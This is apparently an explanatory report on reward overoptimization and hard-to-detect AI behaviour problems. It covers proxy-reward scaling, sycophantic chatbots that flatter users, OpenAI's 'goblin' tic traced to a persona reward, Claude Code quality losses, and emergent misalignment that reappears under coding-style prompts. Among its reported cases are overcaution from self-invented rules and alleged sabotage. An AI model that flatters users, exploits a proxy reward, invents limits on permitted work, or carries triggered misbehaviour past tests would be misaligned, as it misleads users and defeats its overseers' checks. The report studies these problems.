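The reward peaks where its slope, a − b − b ln d, reaches zero, at d = e^(a/b − 1). Because a/b is in the exponent, a small change in b moves the peak a long way. Lowering b from 0.3 to 0.25 raises the reward at d = 5 from 2.6 to 3.0, but it moves the peak from d = 10.3 to d = 20.1. One early measurement, even a fairly accurate one, is therefore a poor guide to how much further tuning is safe. Several measurements are more informative because they can show the slope falling. With b = 0.3, it drops from 0.7 at d = 1 to 0.2 at d = 5. But this slowdown appears only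 in the true reward, and in the experiments the proxy score kept climbing roughly in proportion to d.

The evaluation horizon here is the amount of further training. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. By that rule, reaching d = 20 takes about four times as many steps as reaching d = 5. Adding a penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the model moved but did not raise the true reward at a given distance, so the developer would still need to know where to stop.

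The researchers chose the formula because it fitted better than the other forms they tried, but it fails near d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep gain. The strongest test of their approach came from a simpler method, in which the model writes n responses and the reward model picks the best. They chose a similar formula for this method using data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000.

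*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. The same formula fitted the results, but a quadratic curve in d had a similar error, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

The location of the peak also depends on how many ratings the developer has collected. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the permitted KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Ignoring constant factors, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the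 data's limit on the gain by only about 25%. Tuning past that limit risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

Collecting fresh ratings during training may help more. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of periodically refitting the reward model. In the invented example, refitting after every 5 units of d would give four gains of 2.6, or about 10 in total at d = 20, compared with 2.0 from a single reward model. This assumes that a and b stay the same in each round and that the distances add up, which the researchers had not checked.

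Collecting new ratings corrects a reward model that predicts ratings badly, but it doesn't fix ratings that are a poor guide to what helps the user. Gao and colleagues noted that their experiment left out this second problem, because it treated the gold score as the truth by definition. The second problem caused customers to be misled in the shopping experiments, where a chatbot could have learned to oversell televisions even if its reward model had predicted immediate satisfaction perfectly.

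### Agreeable advice and what happens to people afterwards

Advice about a quarrel can't be checked against a feature table, so it is harder to establish that a high rating was a mistake. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour and others to one that disapproved of it. Those whose behaviour was endorsed rated the answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. They also rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

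The effects on people's judgements were larger in two further experiments, where 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute that an online community had judged to be their fault. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who received disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received agreeable ones.

These experiments compare participants' ratings with their intentions, both recorded straight after the advice. The researchers did not follow up to see whether participants apologised or whether the relationship suffered. It is reasonable to infer later harm, but the inference is weaker for the real disputes than for the imagined ones. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chats about real disputes, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

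In the live chats, according to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and unacceptable. There was no neutral chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from agreement and how much from disapproval. Conlon and Schwardmann used an ordinary chatbot as the comparison, which might explain why their participants did not prefer extra sycophancy, since people may dislike criticism without wanting more and more praise.

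Records of real use can sometimes show what happened next. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and two research partners, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe form, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

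In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This fits the shopping experiments but doesn't establish the same cause. Only some users leave ratings, and people who bring up personal troubles might rate any sympathetic answer generously. The researchers also acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an assistant. Training without thumbs ratings would not necessarily solve the problem, since a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher.

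In most of these conversations, the harm is again inferred. To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues analysed each transcript separately, so they could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. They did find some later outcomes. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. These cases show that the harm happens, but not how often, because the transcripts don't record outcomes that users never mention.

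*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers used standard questionnaires to measure outcomes such as loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. A trial of this kind can detect effects that build up with repeated use, but its outcomes describe how people are faring overall and cannot identify which highly rated answer turned out to be bad advice. Lonely people may also turn to a chatbot for company, so a link between heavy use and loneliness would not show which caused the other unless the researchers had assigned the amount of use at random.

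## Creature words in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5: a habit that continued after the feature behind it was retired

A verbal habit is easier to trace to one reward signal than a person's loneliness or a bad decision, because a program can count words. In early 2026 OpenAI investigated why its models kept using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and found that a reward meant for one optional ChatGPT personality had encouraged the habit. Retiring the personality made the words less frequent, but the next model, which launched without that personality, used them more than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, is the main source on the investigation, and nobody outside the company can check its figures.

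### From a small rise to a traced cause

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so staff began checking for verbal tics, expressions that a model repeats whether or not they suit the context. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

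OpenAI understandably did not find this especially alarming. In an invented example, a 175% rise takes a word from 4 responses in 10,000 to 11, and one "little goblin" in an answer does no harm. No test score had dropped either. It mattered more whether the word would keep spreading from one model to the next, which can only be seen by tracking its frequency over time.

GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI looked for the source of the words. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which changed the system prompt. The prompt for "Nerdy" described a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet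 would have been spread more evenly across responses. But a third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt, so the prompt could not fully explain the habit.

### What the reward audit compared

Because the habit had grown from one release to the next, OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the reward scores of training responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of responses to the same task without either word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out.

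Comparing responses to the same task keeps differences between tasks from distorting the result. A request for a fantasy story will produce goblins whatever the reward, and stories may score higher or lower than other tasks for unrelated reasons. Suppose a model writes eight explanations of the same software bug, and three call the bug a gremlin. If those three average 0.74 on the Nerdy reward and the other five average 0.68, the creature words have an uplift of 0.06. OpenAI found a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, which shows how consistently the reward favoured the words but not how strongly.

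The audit also doesn't establish whether the reward favoured the creature words themselves or a playful style that often included them. An explanation that mentions a gremlin is probably more playful in other ways too. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "gremlin" with "bug" in finished responses and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. The distinction affects the remedy, because a reward for general whimsy would encourage other odd words as well. OpenAI later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, which fits the broader explanation.

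A reward audit of this kind requires labelling the outputs, which a word search could do here. For sycophancy, a developer would need a person or a model to judge every response, and mistakes in those judgements would make the comparison less reliable. Developers also have to suspect a fault before they can audit for it, and OpenAI could check its rewards for "goblin" only because staff had already noticed the word in the models' responses.

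### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit was spreading, it tracked the rate of creature words during training with and without that prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If the rate with the prompt had gone from 1% to 5%, for example, the rate without it might have gone from 0.02% to 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% is still tiny, but ChatGPT gave 39 times as many responses without the Nerdy prompt as with it.

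OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could carry the habit further:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the playful responses that score well contain a creature word.
3. Training makes such responses more likely, so the word appears in more of the model's output.
4. Developers reuse some of this output as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns to imitate the examples, including the word, and produces it more readily.

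The fourth step makes the habit hard to remove. Once a response becomes a fine-tuning example, models learn the word from it even without the reward that first encouraged it, so a developer can delete the reward and still pass the habit on to the next model. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". This is evidence for the loop, but it doesn't show how many of the examples trace back to Nerdy training, and OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from that training.

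Outside researchers have since tested part of this explanation on small open models. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on responses that always mentioned a goblin, using the same system prompt for every example. They then measured how often the models mentioned goblins when answering new questions under that prompt and under others. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, with a rate 62 percentage points higher than under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others.

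The order of training also mattered. Models trained only under persona prompts mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under those prompts and 0.4% under others. When the researchers first trained the habit without any system prompt, the same persona training brought the rates to 72.8% and 68.0%. The first stage alone had produced a rate of 46.4% under other prompts, so persona training added more than 20 points there, compared with almost nothing when it came first.

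This suggests that a habit rewarded in only one personality may stay there if the model didn't already have it, but spread if the model had already picked it up from ordinary training data. OpenAI's loop would create the second situation. The experiment is a loose analogy, because Zhao and colleagues used supervised examples that all contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's models learned from a reward that tended to favour the word.

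They also found a way to limit the habit's spread to other prompts. While training the model under one prompt, they penalised it for changing its answers when there was no system prompt. For the models trained as a "helpful assistant", this cut the rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% in Qwen and from 50.5% to 6.1% in Llama, without lowering the rate under the training prompt. These rates were measured straight after training, and it is unknown whether the effect would last through another round.

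### Removing the feature, the reward, the data and the symptom

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. For later training, it removed the reward signal that favoured creature words and filtered out training data that contained them. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees who tried it in Codex immediately noticed its references to goblins. OpenAI then added an instruction to the Codex prompt.

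| What OpenAI removed | What the change affects | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| The feature: the Nerdy personality | The prompt under which the words were most common | The habit under every other prompt |
| The reward that favoured the words | Scores in later training | Models already trained, and saved outputs that contain the words |
| The data: examples with creature words | What later models learn to imitate | Models already trained, and similar tics that use other words |
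| The symptom: creature words in Codex | Answers written with the new instruction | The habit wherever the model runs without the instruction |

Retiring the Nerdy personality had a quick effect, and OpenAI attributes a drop in goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking to it. Much of such a drop comes simply from removing Nerdy's responses from the total. If everyone who had used Nerdy had switched to another personality that mentioned goblins at the usual rate, total mentions in ChatGPT would have fallen by about 66% without any change to the model. A developer watching the total could have concluded that the problem was two-thirds solved, even though the other 97.5% of responses mentioned goblins as often as before.

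The use of creature words rose again from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality. In the terms used earlier, the habit was a delayed side effect of the reward, not decay, because retiring the personality had never removed the habit from the model or the training data. It spread to responses, and later to a model, that nobody had intended to have the Nerdy style. The fix needed to be checked after the next round of training, because watching GPT-5.4 for more weeks would have shown the lower rate holding steady, with no sign of the coming increase.

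The published evidence isn't enough to tell how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the data. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained the words, but OpenAI does not say whether the model's training also used the Nerdy reward. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to train one copy without the reward, another without the affected examples and a third without either, then compare them with an unchanged copy. OpenAI has published no such comparison, which would be expensive for a large model.

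### The instruction in Codex and what short tests found

In the Codex prompt, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 never to mention creatures, from goblins to pigeons, unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, and became public when OpenAI posted the prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI published its explanation later that week.

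An instruction like this can work immediately, but only where the developer puts it. The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* that users who ran GPT-5.5 through OpenClaw, a tool for handing tasks to AI agents, found that it kept calling bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". Arena, which collects people's conversations with many models, posted a chart of creature words in successive GPT models and pointed out that it used no such instruction. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with the goblin lines deleted, for anyone who wanted the creatures back. OpenAI did not publish counts of creature words with and without the instruction, so the size of the effect is unknown.

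A quick test could easily have missed the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes about an hour of experiments with five GPT models, run just before OpenAI's explanation appeared. The author asked each model short questions ten times, with and without the Codex prompt. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.2 looked more prone to mention goblins than GPT-5.5 because, when asked without the Codex prompt for its favourite word beginning with g and ending with n, it chose "goblin" in eight of ten runs.

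The author took these results as evidence against a cause in reinforcement learning and leaned towards explaining the habit as a weak tendency that coding personas sometimes bring out. But OpenAI's audit supports such a cause. Ten clean runs are too few to rule out a true rate as high as 26%, though the choice of questions was probably the bigger problem. OpenAI had described a habit of using creatures as metaphors, and a person who calls every software bug a gremlin may still say "giraffe" when asked to name an animal. One reader replied that GPT-5.5 had mentioned goblins every other turn in a conversation whose standing instructions asked for a wry sense of humour. This is a single anecdote, but it comes from the kind of use where the habit would be expected to appear.

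### Models released since GPT-5.5

The first real test of removing the reward and filtering the data is a model trained entirely after those changes. Several newer models may meet that condition. Versions of GPT-5.6 replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. There appears to be no published count of creature words for any of them.

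Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed official documents, research and public discussion up to 1 October and found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models. The complaints they collected about Astra concern dense wording and repeated explanations. None mentions goblins, which is mildly encouraging, but the reviewers chose their sources by hand and were not searching for creature words. Users may also have stopped reporting goblins because the joke had grown old.

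A useful follow-up would report both how often responses contain an expression and how often a reader judges it unnecessary or inappropriate, as Wu and colleagues recommend. Suppose 30 of 1,000 responses mention goblins before a fix, and 20 of those are fantasy stories that users asked for. If the fix removes only the other ten mentions, it eliminates the unwanted use, but the raw count falls by just a third. The count would fall by two-thirds if the fix instead removed the goblins from the stories and left the ten unwanted mentions in place.

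OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so filtering the training data by words alone could discard good examples along with the tics. It has not published a test of whether its filter made later models worse at writing about folklore or animals.

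## Undetected quality losses in Claude, August 2025 to April 2026

A program can't detect a general loss of quality by counting a single word, as it can with "goblin". In March 2026 users began complaining that Claude Code had become worse at programming, and Anthropic removed the last of three causes on 20 April. Anthropic's report of 23 April traces the complaints to changes in the software and instructions around the model, each of which the company had intended as an improvement. The changes also affected two related products, Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, but not the API.

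### Lower reasoning effort by default

An effort setting in Claude Code controls how much Claude reasons before it answers. Anthropic set the default to high when it released Opus 4.6 in February. Some users then found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Long reasoning also used up their allowance faster. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium.

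Anthropic's tests had already shown that at medium effort the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, which Anthropic judged a good trade. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium, though not necessarily because they were content with it. In a forum thread started by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who posts as bcherny, one user reported losing perhaps a day's work and learning of the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived".

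Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April after further complaints. More testing of the same kind would hardly have changed the original decision, because Anthropic knew about the loss and misjudged how much users would mind. An average score can also hide a large loss on some tasks. If success drops from 60% to 40% on the hardest tenth of tasks and stays the same on the rest, the overall score falls by only two points, but people who use the tool mainly for hard tasks lose a third of their successes.

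### Reasoning discarded after an idle hour

Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model's input on each new turn includes the reasons for its previous edits. Anthropic keeps a temporary processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. If the user is inactive for long enough, the cache expires and the model has to process the whole conversation again on the next request.

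On 26 March Anthropic released a change to make that request cheaper. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was meant to clear the older reasoning once, then resume sending the full reasoning history. Because of a bug, it also cleared the reasoning on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block.

In an invented session, Claude produces one block of reasoning per turn, and the user takes a 90-minute break after turn 5. On turn 6, Claude Code sends only the reasoning from turn 5, as intended. By turn 10, Claude should have at least the reasoning from turns 5 to 9, but it has only turn 9's, so it can see what it did in earlier turns but not why. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning disappeared.

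Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The repeated clearing also kept making the cache useless, so a change meant to save users money probably cost them more. Anthropic believes the cache problem is why some people's allowances ran out unexpectedly fast.

To reveal this bug, a tester had to leave a session idle for an hour and then send more than one message. The first message after the wait was not enough, because turn 6 is the same with or without the bug. A test in a fresh session could not have revealed it, however many turns it ran. Anthropic called sessions resumed after a long break a corner case, but some people use them routinely. The software developer Simon Willison had 11 of them open when he read the report, and he estimated that he spent more time prompting in these "stale" sessions than in recent ones (Willison, 2026).

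The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and Anthropic released a fix on 10 April.

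Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. With the relevant code repositories available, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew the code had a bug, and it did not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

### A limit on answer length

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, which helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens (the word fragments that models process and users pay for). When Anthropic released the model on 16 April, the company added the instruction for shorter messages to Claude Code's system prompt. The instruction, which had passed weeks of tests, limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail.

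While investigating the complaints, staff ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. They also used a broader set of evaluations than before. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Removing a line from the finished prompt can reveal a fault that doesn't appear when the line is added to the old prompt. Anthropic says the length limit hurt coding in combination with other prompt changes. Suppose a model scores 80 with neither of two new lines, 80 with either one alone, and 77 with both. Adding either line to the old prompt does no harm, but removing either from the finished prompt recovers three points. Removing one line at a time can also miss a fault. If the score is 77 with either line or both, staff would have to remove both to see the damage.

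A drop this small is easy to miss. A developer needs about 3,750 independent attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 70% to 67%, at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number. Anthropic didn't publish its sample sizes or say how many other evaluations showed no drop. If staff ran 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. The matching result in two models makes a chance result less likely.

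### Why the complaints looked like ordinary variation

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first it could not easily tell them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. Each fault affected different sessions at different times. For example, one user, Ana, might keep the default settings and return to old sessions after long breaks, while another, Ben, might always set effort to high and start a new session for each task.

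| Dates in 2026 | Faults present | Ana's experience | Ben's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower default effort | Worse | Normal |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower default effort, discarded reasoning | Worse still | Normal |
| 7–9 April | Discarded reasoning | Worse | Normal |
| 10–15 April | None of the three | Normal | Normal |
| 16–19 April | Length limit | Worse | Worse |

Ana and Ben could have posted conflicting reports on a forum for a month, and both would have been right. Ben would naturally have blamed Opus 4.7, which was released on the same day as the length limit. The overlapping changes also made fixes hard to judge. After Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, Ana's resumed sessions were still losing their reasoning, so a correct fix might have looked useless to her.

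Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) described people exchanging anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed. It appeared on 16 April, when two of the faults were gone and just before or just after Anthropic introduced the third.

### Stella Laurenzo's audit of session logs

In early April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint on GitHub. benvanik (2026), the developer who supplied the logs, posted the full text in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and noted that Claude had produced it from his data. The complaint's audit covers 6,852 session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, from four programming projects between 30 January and 1 April. It counts Claude's actions, such as reading or editing a file, and the user's responses.

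| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The audit also estimates the length of Claude's reasoning from the signature, a string of characters attached to each reasoning block. Claude Code had stopped showing the reasoning in March, but the signatures remained. In 7,146 blocks where both were available, the length of the signature correlated closely with the length of the reasoning. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February.

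The audit links the loss of quality to hiding the reasoning. bcherny replied that this change affected only the display. He pointed instead to the lower default effort and to a 9 February change that let Opus 4.6 decide how long to think, and wrote that Anthropic had evaluated both carefully. The caching bug was active when he replied, but he did not mention it. Anthropic's explanation was true for some of the complaints, which may have made it less obvious that there was another cause.

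InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* finds that the audit's symptoms closely match the three causes in Anthropic's report. The dates match less well. More than four-fifths of the fall in files read per edit occurred in the period ending on 7 March, and nearly all of that period came before the effort change. The logs end six days after the caching bug began and two weeks before the length limit. The February change to Opus 4.6's thinking fits the timing better, but Anthropic's report does not count it as a cause. In a later exchange with bcherny, one reader interpreted his comments as acknowledging a bug that made Claude think too little in this mode.

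The audit cannot settle the question, because the work changed as well. The developer ran one to three sessions at a time in February and between five and more than ten in March, across more projects. The early period contains about 1,200 edits and the later one about 15,000. Ten of the early period's 14 days came before the new thinking mode. The audit also reports that a script for catching Claude's excuses to stop working fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the developer wrote the script in response to such excuses, so it may not have existed earlier.

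The finished code was also never graded blind, by someone who did not know when Claude had written it. The audit is better evidence that Claude's behaviour changed in one person's projects than that any particular setting caused the change. However, it examined long sessions of real work, where Anthropic's own tests were weak. A rising rate of interruptions across many users could serve as an early warning.

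### The infrastructure faults of August 2025

Claude's quality had also dropped unnoticed the previous summer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its models.

From 5 August, Anthropic's routing software mistakenly sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a much worse experience than the average user. A separate misconfiguration, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious syntax errors into code.

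The remaining fault came from an attempted fix. To choose each token, Claude's software calculates a probability for every candidate and picks from the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that on TPUs, Google's AI chips, the software occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, a setting where it should always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround.

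In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers traced the loss to steps that used different numerical precision and could therefore identify different tokens as the most likely. On 26 August they released a rewrite that corrected the mismatch, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. Removing it exposed a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens quickly, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

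The newly exposed bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), and it could appear or disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, so a successful rerun was weak evidence that the bug was gone. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

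Anthropic announced that some problems were fixed before it had found all the affected models. In late August it undid the faulty update for Opus 4.1 and then found that Opus 4 had the same problem, according to a notice quoted by Willison. In a later notice, which Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, Anthropic said it had resolved the sampling fault after a repair for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the affected models in *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident. The repairs may still have worked on the models that received them.

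Anthropic says its evaluations missed the losses partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A wrong token during a programming task may add a step without changing the test result, although the user sees the mistake. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Staff knew that complaints were rising but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes.

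### Promised changes and the evidence since

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish working systems from broken ones, continuous quality tests on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. In April 2026 it promised to:

- have more employees use the exact public version of Claude Code;
- improve its automated code reviewer and give it more repositories as context;
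- run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue testing the effect of individual lines;
- limit instructions written for one model to that model;
- use soak periods, broader evaluations and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce intelligence.

The 2025 measures did not prevent the losses of spring 2026, but they targeted the servers, and the new faults were in Claude Code. In 2026, Anthropic immediately confirmed that its servers were not at fault, which may mean that its monitoring had improved. But it still depended on users, and in both reports it credits their feedback and specific examples with helping it identify the faults.

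The April promises address the length limit more directly than the caching bug. One promise is to test every prompt change on a broader set of tasks, and such testing exposed the length limit. Another is to have employees use the public version, but that would not reliably have exposed the caching bug, because the display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions there too. None of the promises specifically mentions testing sessions that resume after a long break.

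Anthropic does not appear to have published results showing whether the new measures work, and there is little outside evidence. InfoQ cites a Reddit user who said that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic had withdrawn the length limit. The user got better results with a workaround that countered these instructions. But the phrases the user quoted are not the withdrawn word limits, and the workaround targeted five problems at once, so the improvement may not have come from countering the instructions to be brief.

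Some outsiders now run daily tests. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes one project, prompted by the September 2025 report, that runs Claude Code every day on a fixed set of programming tasks. Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, reports that Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed about 65% of such tasks for a month and then fell to about 52% within a week. He does not know why. He also sells a service that lets customers switch between models. If his figures are right, performance dropped by much more than 3% after Anthropic had announced its new controls. Even a reliable daily benchmark would probably miss a fault like the caching bug, because benchmark tasks do not normally pause for an hour.

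Complaints about long tasks have continued with newer models. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, some users accused Claude of deliberately sabotaging their work. Edwin Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, denied this and attributed part of the behaviour to excessive caution, in which Claude keeps following rules it has made up during a long task. He said the problem also occurred in Opus 5.5 and in Anthropic's own work.

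## Retraining misbehaving models that then pass the standard test

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces other kinds that were not in the training data.

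Several kinds of retraining bring the misbehaviour close to zero on the usual test. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the misbehaviour often came back when they made the prompts look more like the original bad data, which they call conditional misalignment. The models had not changed between the two tests, so in the terms used earlier this is late discovery, not decay. The caching bug in Claude Code was also discovered late, because it could only be seen in a session resumed after a long break, but here a few extra lines in the prompt are enough to reveal the misbehaviour.

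### The standard test and the altered prompt

The standard test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. Dubiński and colleagues collected 100 answers to each question and had GPT-4o judge them. In the main experiments they trained three copies of each model, so a typical result is based on about 2,400 answers.

The researchers then asked the same questions but used a system prompt to tell the model to write its answer inside a Python string. The format resembles the insecure code data, but the prompt contains no harmful request, and an unmodified GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with it.

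In the original experiments with GPT-4o, misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked programming, which was an early hint that the format mattered. The format matters more after a fix has brought the standard score down to zero, because nobody would have released a model that still scored 20%.

### Diluting the bad examples

Developers are more likely to let some bad examples slip into a large, mostly good dataset than to train a model only on bad data. Researchers have also proposed adding good data as a fix. To test the effect of mixing good and bad data, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the insecure code combined with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions.

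| Insecure code in the mixture | Model | Misaligned answers, standard test | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The standard test no longer detected the problem in GPT-4o when a tenth of the training data was good, but the problem persisted even when four-fifths of the data was good. Some misalignment appeared under the coding prompt even when insecure code made up only 5% of the mixture.

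The likely reason is that a model can fit bad examples either by becoming worse in general or by becoming worse only when a prompt looks like a programming task. Both work if all the examples are bad. Once the data include good conversations, a model that is worse in general fits those conversations badly, while one that is worse only on prompts that look like programming tasks fits all the data. Dubiński and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. It is consistent with the goblin experiments on small models, where a habit learned under one personality prompt mostly did not spread to other prompts.

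A simpler experiment shows the same thing without any code. The researchers trained models on recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a question about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. It matched the original model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to the ordinary questions too, so a standard test would have been more likely to catch it.

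The triggers can be very common phrases. When the researchers diluted bad security advice with good conversations and trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on the mixture, the model looked fine until they asked it to explain things as if to a complete beginner. A developer might think of testing that phrase if they knew about the bad advice, but would otherwise have no particular reason to.

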